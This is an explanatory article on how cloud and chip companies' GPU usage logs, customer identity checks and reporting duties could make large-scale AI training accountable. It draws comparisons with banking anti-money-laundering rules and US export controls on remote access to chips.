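# Logging GPU Use: How Cloud and Chip Companies' Records Could Make Large-Scale AI Computing Accountable

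## GPUs, rented computing and what a usage log records

GPU usage logging is how data-centre companies record which customer had which artificial intelligence (AI) chips, for how long, and how hard the chips worked. The companies do it to bill customers correctly and find faulty machines. In recent years, researchers and some governments have also taken an interest in these records as a way to oversee AI development. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and use on that scale shows up in the logs. A regulator with access to them might learn who is doing such work, and whether the companies that must report it do so.

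Chips attract this attention because they are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects that an authority can count and an owner can withhold.

### Chips, training and inference

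A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, need similar arithmetic, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Researchers began using GPUs for this around 2010 to 2012. Several companies now make chips just for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the word GPU often covers these too. Compute is the amount of calculation these chips supply, measured either as a total or as a rate.

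Training a neural network sets its weights, the very large number of adjustable values it contains. The chips run examples through the model, work out how each weight should change to reduce the error, make the change and repeat. In a large training run, each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so operators put the chips close together and join them with very fast networks. A group of machines connected this way is called a cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described clusters with thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips. *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* (Prabhudev and Ketkar of Google Cloud, May 2026) described clusters with hundreds of thousands.

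Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One answer takes little compute, and an operator can spread many copies of a model over separate groups of chips. But the total is large when users number around a billion, as OpenAI's do. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. Final training runs are only part of the research and development share. In 2024, at least, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. The same GPU can do any of this work, so an order for GPUs does not show how the customer plans to use them.

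### FLOP, FLOP per second and TPP

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, typically adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU released in 2022 and still common in large clusters, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (NVIDIA's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the values because they are zero.) At 989 trillion a second, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 320 years. Ten thousand H100s running at that speed would take just under twelve days. In practice the run would take longer, because no real job keeps every chip at its peak speed.

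Chip speeds are hard to compare because they depend on bit length. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, 8 bits or, on newer models, 4. Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but usually cause more errors, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. US export controls therefore use a measure that accounts for bit length. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same.

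TPP has legal force in US export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case licensing for some sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. These chips include the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory. The rule sets a separate limit on memory speed, which TPP does not measure. This omission matters more for inference than for training, because memory speed is usually the bottleneck for inference.

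### Who holds the chips, and what they can see

Most large AI chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that use these chips often don't own them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of use by five leading developers in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips into H100s by their peak speed at 8 bits.

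| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (90% range) | Where it mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Its parent, Meta, with some rented |
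| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the time, so these five used less than half. The rest ranked advertisements and videos, served other companies' products, or ran smaller models. Any system for finding large-scale AI development in usage records has to distinguish it from these other uses.

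Three kinds of company hold or house the chips, and their views of the work differ a good deal.

**Companies that rent chips out.** A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) knows who pays, which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours. It can also measure the power its machines draw and the traffic between them. How much it can measure inside the chip depends on the contract. The provider often divides its servers into virtual machines and runs its own software underneath the customer's, where it can take readings. With a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets the whole server and installs all the software. Heim and colleagues judge that activity inside the chip is then hard to measure, although the provider still controls the network. Under either arrangement, the provider does not normally inspect the customer's code or data, and designs its systems so that it cannot.

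**AI developers with their own data centres.** Developers such as Google and Meta can see everything about the jobs they run on their own machines, including the code, the data and the purpose, but no outside company holds records of those jobs. When OpenAI rents from Oracle, by contrast, both companies hold records of the use. Heim and colleagues still count companies that use their own machines as compute providers, so that a developer cannot escape a rule by labelling its use "internal".

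**Colocation firms** supply a building, electricity, cooling and security, and the tenant brings the chips. The firm can meter the tenant's power use and log who enters the building. A very large and steady power draw may suggest AI work, but the firm ordinarily can't see what happens inside the servers and may not know who the tenant's own customers are.

Companies often combine these arrangements. Microsoft rents chips from smaller specialist clouds and rents them out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave in addition to using chips it owns. When a Microsoft customer uses chips from a specialist cloud, that cloud bills Microsoft, and only Microsoft's records would identify the customer. Companies' roles also change quickly. SpaceX built data centres for its own models and now rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google,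 while Anthropic, which has so far rented its computing, reportedly planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

### A sample log entry

A usage log is a time-stamped record of which customer used which chips, for how long and at what load. The invented entry below covers one day on a rented cluster of 4,096 H100s and combines records that a real company would probably keep in separate systems.

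| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account 20418, Larkmoor Systems Ltd | Billing |
| Hardware | 512 servers with 8 H100s each | Billing |
| Period | 3 March 2026, 00:00–24:00 UTC | Billing |
| GPU-hours charged | 98,304 | Billing |
| Job | No. 77153, team "core-a", running since 21 February | Job scheduling |
| Servers assigned to the job | 448 of 512 | Job scheduling |
| Interruptions | Stopped 14:37, restarted 14:52 with one server replaced | Job scheduling |
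| GPU-hours used by the job | 85,120 | Job scheduling |
| GPU utilisation, average | 98% | Chip telemetry |
| Tensor cores active, average | 41% of cycles | Chip telemetry |
| Power per GPU, average | 610 watts | Chip telemetry |
| Temperature, average | 64 °C | Chip telemetry |
| Memory used per GPU | 72 of 80 gigabytes | Chip telemetry |
| Faults | GPU serial no. 1654923004417 stopped responding, 14:36 | Chip telemetry |

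The provider keeps the billing rows so that it can charge customers. They are also the hardest for a customer to distort, since the provider itself allocates the machines and counts the hours. The billing rows alone set an upper limit on the day's computation. If all 4,096 chips had run at their 16-bit peak for the full 24 hours, they would have done about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The scheduling rows come from the software that assigns jobs to machines, and they are usually used to divide up costs. AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* describes a product that does this for clusters shared by several teams. It lists GPU-hours by team and by task. In one worked example, an administrator invoices a team for 200 GPU-hours, of which 170 came from the team's own allowance and 30 from idle machines. In another, a finance department disputes the figures, and the administrator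 settles the matter using timestamps and machine types. The reports go back 180 days unless someone sets a longer period, which is long enough for billing but perhaps too short for an investigation. The customer organisation runs these reports on its own teams. A cloud company that rents out bare servers may have no scheduling rows, and where they exist, the customer chose the label "core-a".

Telemetry is the stream of automatic readings from chips and buildings. NVIDIA supplies monitoring software for its data-centre GPUs, and its *Field Identifiers* lists hundreds of readings, including serial number, power in watts, temperature, memory in use, traffic on the links between chips, and error codes. Some readings need interpretation. The 98% and 41% in the sample are consistent, for example, because a GPU can be busy almost all the time while its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of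 the arithmetic for AI, are active in fewer than half of its cycles. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* treats such counts, taken from hardware counters, as the most accurate picture of what a GPU is doing.

Operators collect telemetry mostly because breakdowns are expensive. When one part fails in a large training run, the whole job may have to restart from its last saved state. Prabhudev and Ketkar put the cost of interruptions in the millions of dollars, and say that some companies buy 10% to 20% more hardware than they need, to keep in reserve. The 64 idle servers in the sample are such a reserve. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that many already gathered readings from servers and clusters to understand and tune their customers' jobs. Every provider has billing data, but only some keep detailed readings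 from inside each chip.

The entry doesn't show what the model was, what data went into it, or why anyone wanted it. It also doesn't establish who Larkmoor Systems really is, since a customer can give a false name or sign up through a shell company. Banks have to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks for this reason, verifying who a client is and who owns or controls it. The January 2026 export rule applies the same idea to AI chips by requiring Chinese buyers to run KYC checks on the people who use the chips remotely.

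### Logging, reporting, verification and enforcement

Heim and colleagues distinguish four activities that proposals for using these records often conflate. Logging, which they call record keeping, means only that the provider collects and stores the records. Reporting means giving the information to an authority, either because officials ask for it under existing legal powers or because a rule requires it without a request, for instance once a training run passes a set amount of compute. Verification means checking whether a statement is true. If Larkmoor declares that it trained several small models in March, the provider can compare that with a log in which a single job occupied 448 servers for weeks. Enforcement means acting on a breach, for example by cutting the customer off.

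Any of these can happen without the next. A provider may hold logs for years that no official sees, and an agency may receive reports that nobody checks. A government can also order a provider to drop a customer based on intelligence unrelated to usage records. The distinction also matters for cost and privacy, because someone can object to sending customer data to a ministry without objecting to the provider keeping it.

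For now, people outside the industry have much less information. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, can query cloud companies' public interfaces to find out which GPU models each location offers, but the companies do not publish how many. Epoch AI bases its figures on power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and its range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google's own records could presumably narrow that range a great deal. But accountants and maintenance engineers shaped those records for their own needs, and they did not have to plan for a customer, or their own employer, hiding information from a regulator. It is still unclear whether records made for business can also serve public accountability.

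## The case for making cloud companies keep and check the records

Rules for large AI models mostly rely on developers to report on themselves. In the US, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, told developers to report how much computation went into their largest models, whether they had trained on biological sequence data, and how the models did in safety tests. Heim and colleagues point out that the order set no method for checking these reports, and they expect developers to have increasing reason to obscure the information.

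Proponents want to involve the cloud company that rents out the chips because it is separate from the developer and already counts chips and hours to bill its customers. If a developer tells the government about a small training run while paying for a very large one, the cloud company has evidence of the larger run. Tax offices do a similar check when they compare a worker's return with the employer's payroll.

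Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, reached the same idea by considering export controls. Once a chip has gone abroad, the seller can't take it back or see what it does. Rented computing is supplied in measured amounts, and the provider can stop it at any time, so a government worried about a particular buyer could allow small uses and block large ones. Egan and Heim prefer this to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they think would push those customers towards other suppliers and leave the US knowing less about them.

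Supporters also expect the scheme to affect few companies. Only a handful of providers have enough chips in one place to train a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability), and only a small number of customers order that much computing power. Governments already impose similar duties on private companies. Airlines check passengers' identities, some countries make telephone companies retain customer data, and cloud companies have to report child sexual abuse material.

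### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud companies: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. Larkmoor Systems, the invented customer in the sample log entry, can illustrate them.

Securing means protecting the customer's model from theft, for example by controlling who can enter the rooms that hold Larkmoor's servers. Large providers already do much of this. Heim and colleagues judge the usual protection good enough against opportunists but not against state-backed hacking groups. Record keeping might mean storing Larkmoor's bills and power readings for several years, so that an investigator could trace a harmful model back to whoever trained it. Verifying means actively checking the customer's claims. If Larkmoor says it is only running a finished model for its users, the provider checks whether the traffic between Larkmoor's servers fits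 that use. Enforcing could mean refusing to release a very large cluster until Larkmoor shows that it has notified the government, or reducing its capacity while someone investigates a problem.

In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep its records private and report to the authorities only when a law or warrant requires it.

Some of these roles are easier than others. Providers already keep records and close accounts, so Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They rate checking identities and recognising large training jobs as "likely feasible". Providers currently cannot confirm what data went into a model without looking at the customer's code or data. Enforcement also needs legal authority. US emergency powers let the government restrict dealings with foreign customers, but Heim and colleagues found no comparable power to make a provider halt a domestic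 developer's training run.

The framework has had some influence. Its four roles also appear in *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### What the provider knows already

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's possible evidence into five categories. A node, in their terms, is a single server.

| Category | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
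|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| Node-level readings | Activity of a chip's cores, use of its memory | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way and at a similar cost |
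| Code and data | Program, training data, settings | No, by design | Nothing to falsify at present, because the provider doesn't see it |

The evidence is most reliable on how much computing was used and least reliable on who used it, so identity checks matter a great deal to the scheme.

The middle rows are harder to judge. A customer can't alter the provider's power readings, but it can disguise a training job by using less efficient algorithms or sending pointless traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues argue that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the lost efficiency might make many disguises too expensive. That is a reasonable expectation for a business trying to avoid paperwork, but a government with a secret military project might pay the extra cost.

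For the last row, they suggest confidential computing. Some newer chips have a sealed area that hides code and data from the machine's owner. In principle, it could prove one fact, such as that a customer ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024, nobody had fully validated this use.

The table draws on the six provider interviews, public information about data collection, and the privacy policies of AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. None of these six companies is Chinese. The sources are decent evidence that the billing and identity data exist, since no provider could run its business without that data. They are weaker evidence for the technical readings, because a privacy policy covers what a company may collect, which can be more than it stores, and six interviews can't establish what the whole industry does.

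### How a check would run

Heim and colleagues offer an example process, which they don't present as a finished policy. Suppose Larkmoor now wants 40,000 chips.

1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model at a sensible cost and speed. Providers tend to specialise, so the list may be short. Customers who use anything else get no further attention.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on that hardware and records the readings, to learn what training and inference look like there. From these it sets simple limits or trains software to tell the jobs apart.
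3. It verifies the customer. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, Larkmoor would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and senior managers, and details of everyone who ultimately owns or controls it. The provider would check these against official registers and sanctions lists.
4. It asks what the chips are for. Larkmoor declares that it will serve a finished model to the public.
5. It compares the declaration with the records. A public service sends and receives internet traffic all the time. A training run has thousands of chips exchanging data with one another at a fairly constant load, with little traffic to the outside.
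6. Where the two don't match, or the software is unsure, people follow up. Larkmoor may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of plan. If it has none, the provider can limit its access or refer the case to the authorities.

The fifth step is the weakest. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

Egan and Heim would require the identity check once a customer's total use passes a set number of FLOP, but a provider can't always tell in advance which customers will reach that limit. The provider would therefore keep a running total and set warnings, for instance at 50% and 80% of the limit. A customer that reached the limit without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect this to be rare. Orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team,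 which may already look into the buyer to make sure it can pay. They also expect most customers to be either far below the limit or well above it.

A serious check would expose a false company name, but a well-funded buyer can hide its identity in more sophisticated ways. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting the banking practice of enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's real owners. Cloud companies could afford this for a few dozen customers, but not for all of them.

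### What happened when banks did this

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking, which has long used KYC checks and compulsory reports. US financial institutions file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They must file a cash report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious-activity report when they judge that something looks wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in that year.

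Investigators use anti-money-laundering reports. The US tax authority, the IRS (2026), reports that its criminal investigators searched the filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of the relevant staff had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to a filing ranges from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in a programme against organised drug crime.

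The reports' contribution is less clear. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing, so investigators mostly used the data to build cases that had started in some other way. The IRS also gives a 98% conviction rate for cases that used filings, but nearly all its cases use them, so the rate is weak evidence that filings help.

Complying with financial-crime rules is expensive, though estimates vary by source. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate of $40.7 billion in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. By comparison, the IRS cases that used filings led to a little over $450 million in forfeitures across three years. That figure leaves out money recovered by other agencies and crimes that were deterred, but the gap is very wide. The 11 banks in GAO's sample each spent between $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. Compliance took a larger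 share of operating expenses at small banks, about 2% for the three smallest and under 1% for the three largest.

Much of this work produces reports that nobody follows up. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. A survey by the same group, described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, found that each report took 21.41 hours of work, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98.

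Banks have an interest in such numbers, and an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The figures for cash reports are harder to dismiss because they come from the government's own access data. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that institutions filed some 167 million cash reports over ten years, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Agencies usually don't track which reports helped them, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), so banks don't learn how to write better ones.

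Most academic assessments of anti-money-laundering rules are negative. Judge and Kashyap (2024) write in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the system "seems far from effective", though they add that effectiveness is hard to measure. In *Anti-money laundering*, Pol (2020) estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what they recover. He cautions that the data are poor and his findings are not definitive.

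Cloud companies would probably do better on cost, because only a few could rent out enough chips for a frontier model, whereas about 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN. How useful their records would be depends more on which parts of the banking system a government copies.

Requiring a report for every training run above a fixed size would resemble the cash-reporting rule for banks. Cash reports outnumber suspicious-activity reports by more than four to one, but they prompted only 9.2% of the IRS investigations that began with a filing, while suspicious-activity reports prompted 89.3%. This supports Heim and colleagues' suggestion that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. But bank staff know roughly what normal looks like because they see millions of ordinary transactions, whereas a cloud company would have to judge a handful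 of unusual customers without seeing what their programs do.

Fixed limits also become outdated. The $10,000 limit dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that this adjustment would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The IRS defends the current limit because almost half of its new investigations involve someone with a cash report below $20,000. Egan and Heim want regular reviews of the computing limit from the start.

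A less familiar part of the banking rules may be the best model for usage logs. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency investigating a suspect can send the name through FinCEN to financial institutions, which search their own records and reply if they find a match. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive replies. If cloud companies kept their logs and answered specific questions in this way, no agency would accumulate large numbers of unread filings. This would also reduce the danger, raised by Sastry and colleagues, that a regulator's collection of reports on frontier development would be a prime target for spies.

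These rules work only if the intermediaries follow them. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the cash-reporting requirement, and banks largely failed to comply. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but evasion also rose sharply as customers split their deposits to stay below the limit. Each year between 2015 and 2018, examiners still cited violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised. Egan and Heim conclude that a cloud regulator should show early on that it will impose serious penalties. They admit that the regulator might struggle to spot a provider's failures because the provider would understand the technology much better.

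### Energy reports, common accounts and voluntary checks

Data-centre operators already have to report some information to governments, mainly about energy. The EU requires annual figures from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. According to Heim and colleagues, these figures include energy use, installed power, data traffic and the amount of data stored, and the first reports were due in May 2024. An H100 needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so fewer than 400 of them would be enough to reach the threshold.

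A bill before the US Congress would set a reporting threshold a hundred times higher. H.R. 9183, introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. That is enough power for more than 30,000 H100s. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late. A 2024 Senate bill would only have set up a voluntary system. Broadband Breakfast describes the change in *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) and expects the bill to get more attention once Democrats take control of the House in January.

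These rules show that legislators can define a large data centre and place a duty on its operator. But the reports they require reveal very little about AI development. The operator of a site that trained a frontier model all year could file much the same energy figures as the operator of a site that ranked advertisements, and neither would have to name a customer.

A more basic problem with usage records is that companies count usage differently. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has called for standard compute accounts and compares them with financial ones. A business with money in several banks can combine its accounts because everyone follows the same accounting principles, but a developer that uses AWS and Google has no shared rules for combining its compute records. Two honest providers could report different totals for identical jobs, for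 example if one counted all the hours a customer reserved and the other counted only the hours when chips were busy. CSET wants standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to work out common rules with the large companies that already track their own use.

Some of the pressure for customer checks has come from the industry. In 2023 Microsoft proposed a KYC requirement for advanced AI in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and Egan and Heim see this as goodwill that a regulator could build on. Microsoft also has commercial reasons not to mind such a rule, since it already has the lawyers and compliance staff that a small cloud company would have to hire. Judging by the bank figures, small firms would probably pay proportionally more. Egan and Heim warn that the government would need outside experts to avoid becoming too dependent on the companies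 it regulates.

Providers also do several of the necessary things for their own reasons. They look for fraud, share information with other companies to prevent it, and respond to legally binding government requests. Google and Alibaba have published data from their clusters that researchers can use to develop ways of recognising different jobs. But a provider can stop doing anything it does voluntarily, and one that questions its largest customers closely may lose them to a competitor that doesn't.

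### When the developer owns the data centre

The argument so far depends on one company training the model and another keeping the records, but often the same company does both. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use their own or a parent company's machines. Together they account for just over half of the computing in Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers.

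These companies have very detailed records, but no outside customer has to prove its identity, and no invoice passes between businesses with different interests. The same management produces both the declaration of use and the log that should confirm it. Security and record keeping would work much as before, but verification would amount to a more detailed self-report, and enforcement would depend on a company switching off its own project.

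Renting from a cloud company doesn't always prevent false reporting. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon has with Anthropic, and both partners gain when the developer moves fast. Heim and colleagues write that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." A developer that rents from several unconnected companies is easier to check, because all of them would have to agree to lie.

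They suggest a number of remedies for in-house computing and close partnerships:

- direct inspections by the regulator
- operating licences that a company could lose for breaking the rules
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- limits on the partnerships most likely to encourage collusion
- a register of chip sales, to check whether an operator has declared all its machines.

Inspections and a chip register seem the most promising of these, since they produce evidence that the company did not write itself. Whistleblower schemes can be slow to start. FinCEN has run one since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, but it is not inviting applications for awards until a final rule is issued. Egan and Heim largely leave in-house computing to further research, and think the US government would probably need new legal authority to include it.

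Energy reporting rules can cover these companies more easily, because the EU duty and the proposed US one apply to whoever runs the building, whether or not they have customers. A utility's meter readings aren't enough to identify a training run, but they do put an upper limit on how many chips a site could have been running. If a developer has its own data centres, its electricity and chip suppliers may be the only outside businesses with useful records.

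## The case for making chip sellers and data centres report who uses the chips

US export controls give governments a more specific reason to want customer records. Since 2022, the US has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies and the Chinese military, mainly by restricting who can buy them. A company in Shenzhen that could not legally buy a large cluster of H100s could still rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Chinese companies rented chips this way until November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Renting is almost as good as owning for training a model, because the customer keeps the finished weights when the rental ends.

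MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This may not have broken any rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had earlier advised that those controls did not cover renting out computing, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice.

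People who want tighter controls argue that a ban on sales achieves little while the same chips are for rent, and that chip sellers and data centres should have to find out who uses them. Their argument depends on the seller's leverage over the data centre. US officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia or fine its owner, but the owner will want more chips, and most of the best ones are American designs. If the seller can't ship until the owner gives satisfactory answers about its customers, the owner has a strong reason to answer.

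The task is also simpler in one way than the checks Heim and colleagues propose, because it only requires finding out who ultimately gets the computing and how much of it, not whether a job is training or inference. But a company that the US has barred from buying chips has far more reason to hide behind a shell company than an ordinary cloud customer does.

### Earlier attempts, 2024 to 2026

The Commerce Department first tried to reach foreign users through American cloud companies, proposing in January 2024 that they verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers renting American servers, and the training reports came from Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the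 department had issued a final rule. Even a final rule would have left a large gap, because the proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Chinese company could have rented from an independent provider in Singapore.

In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. It exempted 18 allies and capped how much many other countries could import. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two exceptions to the licence requirement. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A data-centre company could get a general approval to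 build in many countries if it accepted limits on where it put its chips and reported to BIS.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the bureau also warned exporters that data centres training models for Chinese companies were a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A rental could therefore make a chip sale suspicious, but there was still no general limit on renting.

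The January 2026 rule that opened case-by-case licensing for chips such as the H200 dealt with sales to China itself. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the US. The Chinese buyer must run KYC checks, and licence applicants must list certain remote users. This was the first of these rules to make remote use a condition of a sale, but it relies on a company in China, where American inspectors have little access, to screen its own customers. It may also apply to few new sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

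Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Some exporters apparently thought this requirement had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, and on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it had not (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). A Chinese group therefore could not avoid the controls by buying through a Singaporean subsidiary, but it could still rent chips from an unrelated Singaporean company.

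### The November 2026 rule

The US moved to close that gap on 19 November 2026 by publishing an interim final rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, while the public can still comment on it. BIS issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

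Its main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the US if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

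Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. WilmerHale consider this limit low, and point out that the AI Diffusion Rule let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. The 4,096 H100s in the sample log entry for Larkmoor Systems total about 65 million TPP, more than five times the limit.

Export law normally governs the movement of goods, but BIS extends the rule to chips that stay where they are by treating a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country. Suppose Larkmoor's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, and Larkmoor rents its cluster from a Malaysian data centre that imported the chips legally for local customers. The data centre must get a licence before it gives Larkmoor access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that this duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, including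 an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

The rule counts a customer's chips across "linked" data centres, so an operator can't stay below the limit simply by spreading them over several buildings. Centres are linked if a physical or digital network joins them so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule on whether to combine the chips of different restricted companies that use the same centre. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each, for example, would be under the limit separately but over it together. The firm advises operators to document whichever counting method they choose.

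The rule also covers customers' customers. A Singaporean developer might rent chips in Thailand and train a model for a company in Beijing. That counts as providing computing for the Beijing company, as does taking part in such training or supplying the company with a model. A data centre would rarely learn about these arrangements in the normal course of business, because its contract is with the developer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts to require customers to disclose whom they serve.

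#### When a data centre won't answer

A rule that punished only knowing breaches would reward suppliers for not asking questions, so the drafters required them to ask. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use.

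"Knowledge" here is broad enough to include awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Even when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that later renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies would require one.

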